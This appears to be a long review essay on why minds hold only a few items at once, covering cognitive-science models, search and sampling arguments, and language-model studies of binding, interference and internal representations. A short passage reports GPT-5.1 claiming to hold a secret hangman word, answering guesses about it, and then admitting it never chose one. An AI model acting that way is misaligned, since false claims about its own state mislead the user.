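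Frankland and colleagues' account also has to explain why people can hold only a few familiar items. They regard a chunk as a conjunctive code learned through repetition, so a familiar word should have a code quite distinct from those of other words. Yet people can remember only about three or four words when they can't rehearse them. This is probably because they still have to bind each familiar word to its place in a new list. Oberauer found that people mostly lose these bindings rather than the words themselves.

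One recent result may be harder to explain on this account. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits are More Important than Feature Similarity*, Bao, Hardman and colleagues (2025) had people remember two streams of visual information, and found that the overall limit mattered more than feature similarity. If overlap between features caused most of the difficulty, one would expect similarity to matter a great deal. Defenders of the account could reply that even dissimilar items have to share whatever mechanism binds their features together.

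### Sharing between tasks

Musslick, Cohen and Giovanni Petri apply the same idea to the number of tasks a person can do at once. Lecture slides from Princeton University's *Capacity Constraints in Cognitive Function* illustrate it with a 1975 experiment. People could type from a written page while repeating what they heard, but found it much harder to type what they heard while reading aloud from a page.

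Both combinations involve listening, looking, speaking and typing. In the easy one, people repeat speech they hear and type text they see, so the tasks can use separate representations of sounds and spellings. In the hard one, each task converts between sounds and spellings, so both tasks use the same representations for different words at the same time.

The slides also describe a version that uses colour words. People got 74% of trials right when they named the colour of a word while pointing to where it appeared. They got only 5.1% right when they named its colour while pointing left if the word was "red" and right if it was "green", although they scored 87% when they responded to the word's meaning alone. Saying a colour's name and interpreting a colour word both use the verbal representation of that colour.

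A neural network can illustrate why a learner might share representations even though sharing limits how many tasks it can do at once. Suppose the network can receive visual, auditory or tactile information and respond with the voice, the hand or the face. Each pairing of an input with a response is a task, so there are nine. If the tasks share representations, the network needs only three sets of internal units, and what it learns in one task helps with others, but two tasks done at once interfere. With nine separate sets of units, it can do up to three tasks at once, one for each kind of response, but it has to learn each task separately.

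In simulations and mathematical analyses, even modest overlap between tasks' representations greatly reduced the number of tasks a network could do at once. Frankland and colleagues report that making the network larger hardly changes this result. This is because a larger network still has to send tasks through any representations they share. Serial control keeps such tasks from interfering. Garner and Dux's study suggests that practice may do the same by separating their representations.

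The slides distinguish two uses of parallel hardware. Many small computations can interact to produce a single result, as when a neural network recognises a face, or separate computations can work on unrelated tasks. Shared representations help with the first use but hinder the second, which may be why a brain with billions of neurons working together can do so few new tasks at once.

This argument is compatible with a general system doing several tasks at once. An engineer can copy a trained network and give the original and the copy different tasks. Both networks keep all the shared representations that help them generalise, and they do not interfere with each other, but running both takes twice as much hardware. People cannot copy the part of their brain that represents the word "red", so they face a steeper trade-off between generalising and multitasking than a machine whose learned connections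 can be duplicated.

### Limits that come from learning

A system may also have room for many items without learning to use it well. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, tested this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. They trained it on a task that required tracking several symbols. The transformer had access to all its earlier inputs, so unlike a Hopfield network, it did not have to compress them into a small store.

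Sathe and colleagues varied the number of symbols the transformer had to track at once, while controlling for how complicated the task looked on the surface. They found that the more symbols there were, the harder the task was for the network to learn. They suggest that human limits may likewise have arisen from the difficulty of learning to manage working memory, as well as from any anatomical shortage of space.

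Other research from Frank's group at Brown University supports the same conclusion. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's Working Memory Limits Tied to Learning, Not Just Capacity*, the researchers simulated a brain with impaired delivery of dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from success and failure. The model did not learn to use its storage as efficiently, and it combined items into chunks less often. Working memory may therefore depend both on how much storage a person has and on how well they have learned to use it.

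Sathe and colleagues' result is more relevant to general minds because it comes from a system with a very different architecture. But a network that takes longer to learn to manage eight symbols than four might still manage eight perfectly after enough training. The difficulty of learning may therefore explain why learned systems often handle few items, but it doesn't set a maximum.

A mind can generalise without having a small capacity of every kind. Dubova and Sloman (2026), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, explore the possibility that people have more capacity for learning than they need, which could help explain why they both memorise particular observations and find general patterns. Large neural networks can also do both. A large capacity for learning is compatible with a small working memory, because how much a mind can learn is different from how much it can use at once.

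### Where the small number comes from

Frankland and colleagues call the trade-off Miller's Law and express it as a rough relationship: the better an agent's codes support generalisation, the fewer independent items it can process at once. Their formula contains two constants, but they do not derive universal values for them. The law therefore sets no particular limit by itself, and getting a number near seven requires further assumptions.

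Noise is one of them. Frankland and colleagues say the trade-off in their simple simulation disappears without it. Nurisso and colleagues explain that if similarity falls off very steeply and the system can measure it perfectly, the system can do both tests without error. One of any two items will always be very slightly more similar to a probe, however distant both are. With a little noise, the system can no longer detect these differences.

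The noise can be extremely small. An earlier version of the simulation produced the trade-off even though the researchers had not deliberately included any noise. They later found that the computer's rounding of very small numbers had the same effect. They argue that no physical system could be precise enough to avoid the trade-off. This assumption seems reasonable, since every real system has some noise.

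The simulated agent's method of choosing an answer is more open to question. It picks each item with a probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. Suppose the correct item has a similarity of 1 and a neighbouring item 0.6. The agent will pick the neighbour 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 37.5% of the time, even though it has enough information to identify the better match. If it always picked the best match, it would almost never make this mistake at the low levels of noise in the simulation.

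Psychologists have good reasons to model human choices as proportional to similarity, but other minds need not choose this way. Even with proportional choice, the scores depend on the shape of the similarity function. With the all-or-nothing similarity used in the table, a system that treats half of all stimuli as similar scores 75% on both generalisation and identification when there are two items. Nurisso and colleagues also give formulas for similarity that declines gradually around a circle. For the same value of b, those formulas give about 80% for generalisation and 85% for identification.

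In the more detailed model, the small number depends mainly on the length of the codes and on the kind of memory that stores them. Frankland and colleagues use an approximate formula for how many unrelated patterns a Hopfield network with N nodes can store:

**capacity ≈ N / (2 log₂ N)**

With 256 nodes, the capacity is 256 ÷ 16 = 16 patterns, and overlap between the patterns would reduce it. Yet 256 nodes that can each be on or off have about 10⁷⁷ possible states. Frankland and colleagues therefore think an efficient mind would use short codes, since even a short code can represent an enormous number of things. Although such a mind can represent almost anything, it can represent only a few things at once.

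By the same formula, a network with about 43 nodes could store four unrelated patterns, and one with about 770 could store 40. A machine would need codes about 18 times as long to hold ten times as many items, which does not seem impossible. An efficient mind has no reason to lengthen its codes just to represent more possible things, but it might do so if it often benefited from holding more of them at once.

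The choice of a Hopfield network also matters. In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield described related networks that can store far more patterns with the same number of nodes. Frankland and colleagues know of this work but use the older design because, they argue, it records the connections between features with as few assumptions as possible about them, which keeps it flexible enough for new situations. This may be a good description of how people bind features, but it does not show that every flexible system must bind them this way.

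Frankland and colleagues also tried another form of binding, in which combinations of features are represented by the activity of a separate group of nodes rather than by changed connections. The results were similar in a small network of 24 nodes. This is evidence that the trade-off does not depend on one binding mechanism, though both versions use overlapping codes and retrieve items by settling towards the nearest match.

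### Three ways around the trade-off

An ordinary computer avoids interference between items by *exact addressing*. It might store "red, square" at address 1 and "blue, circle" at address 2. Both entries use the same reusable codes for colour and shape, so the computer can represent a red triangle as easily as any other combination. But it doesn't superimpose the entries, so the contents of address 2 don't affect what it reads at address 1. The computer that ran Frankland and colleagues' simulation could keep all 256 items in a test set separate, even while the simulated agent was confusing them.

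Defenders of the argument would probably reply that an address is useful only to a system that already knows where to look. To find whatever is most like an orange berry, a computer has to compare the berry with the stored entries, either one by one, which takes time, or in parallel, which takes more hardware. Frankland and colleagues also point out that their simple simulation ran into a limit even though it stored each item's two properties together. But that limit arose when the agent retrieved items in proportion to their similarity. A system with exact addressing can use compositional codes without confusing its items.

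A mind could instead assign a new conjunctive code, or label, to each item as it appears. It would then need only a supply of unused labels, not a code for every possible combination of features. It could link one label to red and square, and another to blue and circle. To find the colour of the circle, it would find the label linked to circle and follow its other link to blue. The links would last only as long as they were needed, so the features could be reused.

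Frankland and colleagues accept that rapid binding helps, and their detailed model includes a form of it. But they argue that it can only partly remove the limit, because the mind builds the new combinations from features that still overlap. That is true if all the links share the same connections, as they do in a Hopfield network. If each label has its own connections, the links interfere with each other much less. This requires more connections, since every label must be able to link to every feature. The labels also contain no information about similarity, so the mind has to go back to the features to see that a red square resembles an orange one.

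Extra dimensions can also separate items. Two identical red squares are easier to keep apart if their codes include when each appeared. Frankland and colleagues calculate that, for semantic codes of 1,000 bits, using eight dimensions instead of one brings the minimum distance close to the Singleton bound for up to about 300 codes. Beyond that, the distance drops quickly. Coding 10,000 items would require 14 dimensions with only about two values each, which leaves almost no gradual similarity to support generalisation.

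This objection assumes a code of fixed length. If the ten-property code had 10,000 bits instead of 1,000, each property would have 1,000 bits, and the closest items would be about 1,000 bits apart instead of 100. Frankland and colleagues agree that longer codes can compensate for overlap, but they keep the length fixed because a person who meets a new item cannot develop a longer code for it on the spot. A designer, however, could give a machine longer codes from the start. The machine's capacity would then depend partly on its resources, although it would need those resources because it generalises.

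Adding dimensions does not solve every problem of this kind. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) examines systems that turn a picture and a caption into separate lists of numbers and then compare the lists. Longer lists remove some limits on what these systems can retrieve. But the paper also derives a trade-off, unaffected by list length, between treating paraphrases as equivalent and telling apart captions that use similar words with different meanings. The proof applies to systems that compare two finished lists, so the same restriction would not apply to a system that could go back to the picture and check which colour belonged to which shape.

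## Whether holding more items at once would help

A machine with long codes or exact addresses could keep far more than four items distinct, but it might not think any better. Someone with no ready procedure has to try combinations of the items they have in mind, and the number of combinations can grow much faster than the number of items. Four items have 24 possible orders, while ten have more than 3.6 million. If thinking is a search of this kind, enlarging working memory would soon create more combinations than any mind could search.

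### What a million times more hardware buys

Suppose a thinker can handle only four items because it has just enough hardware to check every relevant combination of them in the time available. If it had a million times as much hardware, and the checks divided perfectly among the processors, the number of items it could handle would depend on which combinations it had to check.

| What the thinker checks | Checks with 4 items | New item limit |
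|---|---|---|
| Each item alone | 4 | 4 million |
| Every pair | 6 | about 3,460 |
| Every group of four | 1 | 71 |
| Every subset | 16 | about 24 |
| Every ordering | 24 | 10 |

The thinker can now check 6 million pairs. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so that is enough for about 3,460 items. If the thinker has to check every subset, the same hardware adds only about 20 items, because each extra item doubles the number of subsets and a million is roughly 2²⁰. If it has to check every ordering, it can make 24 million checks, which covers the 3.6 million orders of ten items but not the 39.9 million orders of eleven.

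All of these cases occur in real thinking. A host has to check pairs of guests to see who would quarrel. An engineer may have to check subsets to find parts that fail only in combination, and someone planning a day of errands has to choose an order. The row for groups of four is relevant because Halford and colleagues found that people can relate about four variables in one step. A mind with that limit on each step could search for the four items that belong together among 71 items instead of four.

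Extra hardware is therefore nearly useless only in the worst cases, where the thinker tries every subset or ordering. A Rubik's cube solver that tried every sequence of turns would face a similar problem. Each position has 18 possible turns, so the solver would need a million times more hardware to look about five turns further ahead.

But good solvers rarely try every possibility. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points was the shortest possible. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but their program ruled out huge groups of routes at once by showing that every route in a group was too long.

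People avoid exhaustive search mostly by drawing on experience. Kaj Sotala reviews the evidence in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Novices try to reason carefully through problems and often do badly because they don't know which things matter. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows what to do. In an unfamiliar rescue, the firefighter may imagine attaching a harness in different places and judge whether each would put dangerous force on the person being rescued. The firefighter has no set procedure for this, but can draw on experience to decide what to try. Sotala thinks AI systems must also learn such patterns, since they can't calculate every possibility either.

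Learning them takes good feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out, and each of their cases may be unique. General thinking matters most on really new problems, but these offer the least guidance, so the search is hardest there. But the explosion limits how many combinations a mind can try, not how many items it can usefully keep available. A mind holding 40 items can leave most of their combinations untried, and the extra items may help it decide which combinations to skip.

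### Small groups and quick retrieval

Some researchers have argued that a small capacity is efficient. In 1987, James MacGregor calculated when sorting a list into groups shortens a search. Someone who checks eight items one by one until they find the right one needs 4.5 checks on average. If the items are in two groups of four, the person needs 1.5 checks to find the group and 2.5 to find the item, or 4 in total. With only four items, grouping raises the average from 2.5 checks to 3.

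More generally, finding an item among √n groups of √n items takes √n + 1 checks on average, compared with (n + 1)/2 for an unsorted list, so grouping takes fewer checks once n is above 5.83. If the person checks every item before answering, as people seem to do in very rapid searches of memory, grouping takes 2√n checks instead of n, which is fewer once n is above four. That threshold is close to Cowan's estimate of how many chunks people can hold. David Dirlam calculated in 1972 that groups of about 3.6 are best when the groups themselves form larger groups.

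*Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to mathematical concepts. If a thinker considers at most C options at each level of a hierarchy, finding one of N concepts takes about C log_C N checks. For 4,096 concepts, that is 24 checks with groups of four and 128 with groups of 64, while an unsorted search could take 4,096.

These calculations show how a serial searcher should organise what it knows. They do not show that holding more items would be a disadvantage, since a mind that can hold 64 items can still sort them into groups of four. A machine that compares a target with every entry at once does not need groups. The reduction in search also depends on a hierarchy whose labels show which group to open, and someone facing a new problem may not have one.

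### Small samples and strong impressions

Yaakov Kareev proposed that a small working memory also makes strong relationships easier to notice. People notice that two things go together by comparing the cases they can remember, and working memory limits how many they can compare. Small samples tend to exaggerate strong relationships. Suppose that dark clouds bring rain 80% of the time, and pale clouds stay dry 80% of the time. Someone who thinks back over four days has a 41% chance of finding no exceptions, which would make the rule look perfect. Over 20 days, the chance is only about 1%.

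In *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000), Kareev analyzes relationships between two yes-or-no variables. When the true correlation is above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect relationship, samples of five to nine observations are the most likely to make it look stronger than it is. A small working memory could therefore help people notice strong relationships early.

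Some experiments suggest that holding fewer items can help people make predictions. Kareev, Lieberman and Lev (1997), in *Through a Narrow Window*, compared people with different working-memory capacities in one experiment and gave people samples of different sizes in another. In both, people with lower capacity or smaller samples saw the correlation as stronger and made more accurate predictions.

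But small samples also suggest relationships that do not exist. If clouds had nothing to do with rain, four days would still fit the rule perfectly 6% of the time. Someone who remembers 20 days could also accept the rule without a perfect record. The table shows how often people would accept it under different standards.

| Days remembered | Share of days that must fit | Accepts the rule when it is true | Accepts it when clouds are irrelevant |
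|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 41% | 6% |
| 20 | 100% | 1% | almost never |
| 4 | 70% | 82% | 31% |
| 20 | 70% | 91% | 6% |
| 20 | 60% | 99% | 25% |

The smaller sample does better only if both people insist on a perfect record. Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, found the same pattern in a simulation with samples of five and ten. They scored each sample size by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. Samples of five scored higher when a sample correlation had to reach 0.8 or 0.9 to count as evidence, and samples of ten scored higher when the threshold was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

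Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that Kareev had considered only cases in which a correlation existed. They also said he should have asked how likely a correlation is to be real, given the sample. Kareev answered in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005) that the gains and losses from all the outcomes justify his analysis, and that his critics had overlooked the difference between weak and strong correlations.

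He has a point if missing a real relationship is much worse than believing in a false one. But a person with a larger sample can allow for that by accepting weaker evidence. In the example, someone who remembers 20 days and uses the 60% standard detects the rule more often, and has fewer false alarms, than someone who remembers four days and uses the 70% standard. Cahan and Mor also point out in *Dysfunctional implications of narrow window theory* that small samples can lead people to miss strong correlations as well as to overestimate negligible ones.

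Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, suggested another possible explanation for the experiments, which is that people with low capacity do well because they make simpler predictions, not because they see stronger correlations. If it rains on 80% of days with dark clouds, a person who predicts rain on all of those days will be right 80% of the time. One who predicts rain on 80% of them, to match how often it happens, will be right only 68% of the time.

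To test this, they changed the relationship partway through. According to their models, people making simpler predictions should do worse after the change, while an exaggerated sense of the correlation should help people notice it. In two experiments, people with low capacity did better before the change and people with high capacity did better afterwards, which supports the simpler-predictions account. Unexpectedly, the pattern appeared only in men, which is a reason for some caution. Either way, the advantage of low capacity seems to come from how people used their memories in one kind of task, and a mind with a larger memory could use it the same way.

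### Starting small

A small memory might still help a mind that is learning. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To choose the right form of "see", the network has to remember that the subject was "boys". The network failed when it had its full memory and the whole artificial language from the start, but succeeded when Elman wiped its memory after every three or four words at first, then at gradually longer intervals, and finally not at all.

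Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found no benefit from starting small. Their networks learned languages similar to Elman's without it, and delaying the complicated sentences often made learning worse. Elman's result therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained. Even if it held more widely, it would only support starting with a small memory, because Elman's network ended up with its full memory.

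### Whether a notebook is enough

People can already get round the item limit by writing things down, as they do when multiplying 347 by 682 on paper. If such aids are good enough, a larger working memory would save time but would not let anyone understand anything new.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a strong version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

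The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that apply to new situations, and he thinks people are already close to the best possible efficiency. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes his view that machines' advantages in speed, working memory and recall are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

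The theory of computation supports part of this. Alan Turing's imaginary machine reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states, but with enough tape it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Holding only a few items at once therefore does not restrict what a mind can work out, provided it has a procedure, reliable notes and enough time, but someone doing non-algorithmic cognition does not yet have the procedure.

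Towell objects that a notebook stores items without relating them. A person can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can still consider only a few at a time, and so misses patterns that appear only when all 500 are considered together. Halford's participants had a milder form of this problem. They had the graphs in front of them but still failed when they had to relate five variables.

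Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. The position of each amino acid depends on the others, and Towell argues that people couldn't solve the problem because they were unable to consider all the interactions at once. But the version of AlphaFold that made the breakthrough also needs more than one step to consider the whole protein. It keeps an entry for each pair of amino acids and repeatedly adjusts the entries, partly by comparing them in threes.

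A chain of 400 amino acids contains 79,800 pairs. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need more than nine days without sleep to go through them once, and AlphaFold goes through them dozens of times. A person with a notebook could in principle do the same calculation, but it would take too long to be useful. However, AlphaFold had learned from many known proteins, so it is better evidence of what a trained system can do with many items than of what a general mind could do with a new problem.

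### Ideas with too many parts

The item limit might matter more for inventing an idea than for using one. In *Draft/WIP*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people can create a concept only if they can hold all its component concepts in mind at once. He puts the ordinary limit at four to seven chunks and guesses that whiteboards might raise it to ten. If he is right, nobody could invent an idea that required considering 30 parts at once.

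Raemon proposes chunking as a way around the limit on working memory. Once a concept is familiar, people can treat it as a single chunk and combine it with others. He therefore thinks that progress in a field comes partly from finding better explanations of what is already known. People would be able to grasp an idea with 30 parts once someone found useful concepts that grouped the parts.

Mathematical notation has often reduced how much people must hold in mind at once. Ten equations in ten unknowns can have 100 coefficients, but mathematicians write the whole system as Ax = b and reason about three objects. John Napier devised logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, because he found long multiplications tedious and prone to error. Aenugu argues that limited working memory pushes people to find such abstractions, and that similar limits might help machines discover them. But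 these cases do not show whether a mind with more working memory would have found the same abstractions, or found them sooner. They also cannot show how many ideas people have missed, because those ideas were never recorded.

Discovering a rule can require considering more items together than using it does. Suppose a row of 30 switches controls a light, which is on exactly when an odd number of them are up. Someone who knows the rule can go along the row remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. But if the switches are set at random, someone who watches only four of them, or even 29, will find no connection with the light.

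A larger working memory would not be enough in this case, because someone who could see all 30 switches at once would still have to think of the right rule. It is also unnecessary if the person can touch the switches. Flipping any one switch always changes the light, so they can discover the rule with very little memory by testing one switch at a time, which observation alone doesn't allow. Raemon's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for ideas that have no useful intermediate concepts and that people cannot test one part at a time, though nobody knows how common such ideas are.

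### What would decide between the two views

Extending Halford's experiment could test whether Deutsch or Raemon is right. Researchers could give people unfamiliar problems that differ mainly in how many variables have to be related, and let them use unlimited notes and work for weeks. If Deutsch is right, people should take longer as the number of variables grows but still succeed. If Raemon is right, success rates should drop sharply beyond some number of variables, even with more time. People would have to discover the rules themselves, because following a supplied rule would show only that notes help with calculation.

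Machines allow a cleaner comparison because researchers could limit copies of the same learning system to four, ten or 40 items at a time, while giving them the same notes, training and total computation. They could then see whether the most restricted copies found the same concepts later or never found some of them. Even a clear result might not settle the disagreement if the time needed grew exponentially with the number of parts in a concept. Deutsch could say that the small system would eventually make the discovery, while Raemon could reply that a discovery that takes a million years is out of reach.

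Ideas that machines discover first could further test Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything. If people can always restate these ideas in parts small enough to follow, that would support the claim, even if they could not have found the ideas by themselves. If people repeatedly failed to restate one this way, that would be evidence against the claim, though Deutsch could always reply that nobody had yet found the right explanation.

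## Item limits in language models

A language model can use everything in its context window, the text it can read at one time, while it writes, like a person working with their notes open. The largest windows hold millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If people can hold only a few items in mind because storage is scarce, a language model should be able to handle far more, but whether it can depends on what it has to do with them.

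### How a transformer uses its context

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on all the earlier ones:

1. The current position produces a *query*, a vector that specifies what kind of information to look for.
2. Every earlier position has a *key*, which the model compares with the query, and some content to pass on.
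3. The model scores each match and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. The current position receives an average of all the content, with the best matches counting most.

If position i has a score of sᵢ, its weight is

**exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)**

where the sum covers every position the model can draw on. A transformer does this many times in parallel in each layer.

A language model stores each new token as a separate entry with its own key and content, so new entries don't compete for slots or change earlier ones. But attention finds entries by similarity instead of by exact address, so similar entries can still interfere when the model retrieves them. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every stored entry takes part in every attention computation, and that standard attention can't selectively exclude any of them. An entry can get a weight close to zero only if it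 matches the query poorly, and an outdated entry on the right subject usually matches well.

If the right entry scores 4 points higher than each of its competitors, its weight is about 55 times that of each competitor. It gets 96% of the attention against two competitors, 53% against 49 and only 12% against 399. These figures show how retrieval can fail even when the model has stored every word perfectly. They do not predict the accuracy of real models, which combine many such steps and can learn to make the right entry stand out more.

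The length of a context window is therefore a poor measure of how many items a model can keep distinct and relate to one another. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, note that long-context tests mostly increase difficulty by lengthening the text the model has to search. A model can pass many such tests by finding one good match, but that isn't enough to tell many similar entries apart or to remember which colour belongs to which shape.

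### Pictures whose objects share features

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a visual search task from human psychology. The models had to determine whether a target was present among the 4 to 50 distractors in each picture.

All four models were always right when the target was a green circle among red circles, however many circles there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The target in the second task shares its colour with the Ts and its shape with the other Ls, so the model has to match each colour to its shape. People can do this by attending to the objects one at a time, but they also do worse with more objects when they have to answer quickly.

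The models counted up to about five objects accurately, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. One would expect this pattern if similar objects interfere with each other.

In the most direct test, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe pictures of 8 to 15 objects. They counted the *feature triplets* in each picture, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X that is not there. The models made the most errors on pictures with the most triplets. Image generators showed the same pattern when drawing such scenes from descriptions.

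A blurred or incomplete view of the picture would not easily explain these results, because the number of shared features mattered as well as the number of objects. But Frankland, Webb and Cohen, who had proposed that shared features cause capacity limits, co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral test of the theory.

The models in these experiments are now old. A year later, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models internally tell objects apart with indices based on location, regardless of what the objects look like. This is close to giving each item a temporary label, and the models learned to do it without anyone designing it. Assouel and colleagues traced the remaining binding errors to failures of these indices.

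*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision-language models as markedly worse than the brain at binding, especially in cluttered scenes and when objects share features. The studies it cites for this are from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The main change since 2024 is in the explanation for these failures. If models already have a working method of binding but apply it unreliably, better training might make it more reliable.

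### Values that keep changing

Wang and Sun tested models with text, which avoids the problem of reading a picture. In their task, the right answer is always in the text and the prompt specifies exactly what to look for. They gave models a long stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream repeatedly gave each of 46 categories a new word, in shuffled order, and at the end the model had to give the latest word for each category. This creates what psychologists call *proactive interference*, in which old information disrupts memory for new information.

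With three words per category, the medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. They picked out 46 current words from 138 entries, far more than a person could keep in mind. As the number of words per category rose to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. At 400, the largest models still did fairly well, while all except one of the medium-sized models scored zero. At first, the wrong answers were mostly words that had recently been current. As interference increased, they came from further back, and eventually many were words that had never appeared in the text.

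A longer stream also means a longer text, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the length fixed. All 46 categories received either 125 or 350 words, but the number of categories for which the model had to give the latest word varied. Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, was almost always right when it had to track two categories, and right less than 5% of the time when it had to track all 46. Text length alone cannot explain this drop, but tracking more categories also required a longer answer, so the control does not completely isolate the effect of the number of items tracked.

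Wang and Sun conclude that all these declines draw on a single limited resource, like human working memory. One of their arguments is that accuracy also fell when they made each answer longer by joining several words. With ten words, every model scored below 40%. But this could happen without a shared resource. If an answer counts only when the whole string is right, a model that gets each word right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

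The models were also bad at discarding old information on request. Telling them to forget all previous words in a category raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and their errors then clustered around where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake question and answer partway through, as though the task had ended and a new one had begun. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 words per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. Letting models write out their reasoning first usually did not help.

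The paper contrasts this with human experiments in which performance levels off as old information accumulates, apparently because people can detach outdated associations. The comparison is fair for one or two categories, but a person tracking 46 without notes would presumably fail long before the interference built up.

### Which models resist interference

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the task with 39 models and up to 300 words per category. Average accuracy for the latest word fell from 94% to 3%. Accuracy for the first word in each category stayed around 95% up to 50 words per category and was still 25% at 300.

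People tested on similar lists usually show the reverse, with new information disrupting old more than old disrupts new, so the models probably did not copy their weakness from human writing. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that it comes from attention, which lets every later position draw on a token, so early tokens can influence more positions than late ones.

They summarised each model's accuracy for the latest word in a score with a maximum of about 188. The range was very wide:

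| Model | Score for the latest word |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 138 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 124 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 120 |
| GPT-5 | 99 |
| o3 | 76 |
| o1 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored about 91% of the maximum, so a transformer can largely resist this kind of interference at the levels tested. But newer and generally more capable models do not reliably resist it better. GPT-5 scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and generally far weaker model, and o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored near the bottom.

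It is unclear whether larger models resist interference better. Wang and Sun found that they did, while context window length made no significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicted memory for the first word but not for the latest. Their size estimates are doubtful, however, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. They list GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, at the same 2.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns).

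With 200 or more words per category, accuracy for the latest word was usually either above 85% or below 5%. If each of 46 words were separately hard to retrieve, we would expect more scores in between. The pattern suggests instead that the model sometimes uses the wrong method to choose its answers for the whole list. If so, the test is a poor measure of how many items the model can keep apart.

### Content that is not in the text

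In all these tests, the model can look back at its context to find the answer, whereas people in a memory experiment see items one after another and have to hold them in working memory. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this objection. A closer equivalent would be to ask a model to think of a number between one and ten without writing it down.

It is difficult to tell whether a model has settled on a number. If it says it has a number in mind and the number is not 4, both statements could be true, or it could have no number at all. One check is to continue the same conversation ten separate times, asking about a different number each time. Someone who had settled on a number would say yes exactly once.

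*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes an example of a game hosted by GPT-5.1. The model claimed to be thinking of a five-letter word and told the player that the word had no A. When asked to be honest, it replied that it had never chosen a word and had no hidden place to store one.

That reply is not good evidence either, because a model may not be able to report accurately on its own workings. The design of a transformer also doesn't rule out a secret word. The model could compute one in its middle layers while writing that it had thought of a word, and later positions could retrieve it by attention. Researchers have to look inside models to find out whether they ever hold unspoken content like this.

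### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied several versions of the model. They aimed to find the parts of a model's internal activity that it could put into words if something called for it, whether or not it did.

They start with the vector at one position in a middle layer, and ask how a small change to it would alter the model's output there and at later positions. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

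**J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)**

Here h is the vector in the named layer, and the derivative measures how much a change in one vector changes the other. Averaging removes effects specific to one context. The researchers combine J with the step that normally turns final vectors into words, which lets them list the words that a vector tends to make the model produce. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*.

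The lens assigns a direction to each word in the model's vocabulary. The *J-space* is the set of vectors formed by adding together a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

The lens picked up content that the model had not written. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space. When it had to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in one set of layers and "seven" in later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can therefore hold at least some content without writing it, regardless of what GPT-5.1 did in the game of hangman.

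Gurnee and colleagues swapped words in the J-space to test whether the model uses them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to separate questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Over a wider range of words and questions, though, swaps at normal strength succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials.

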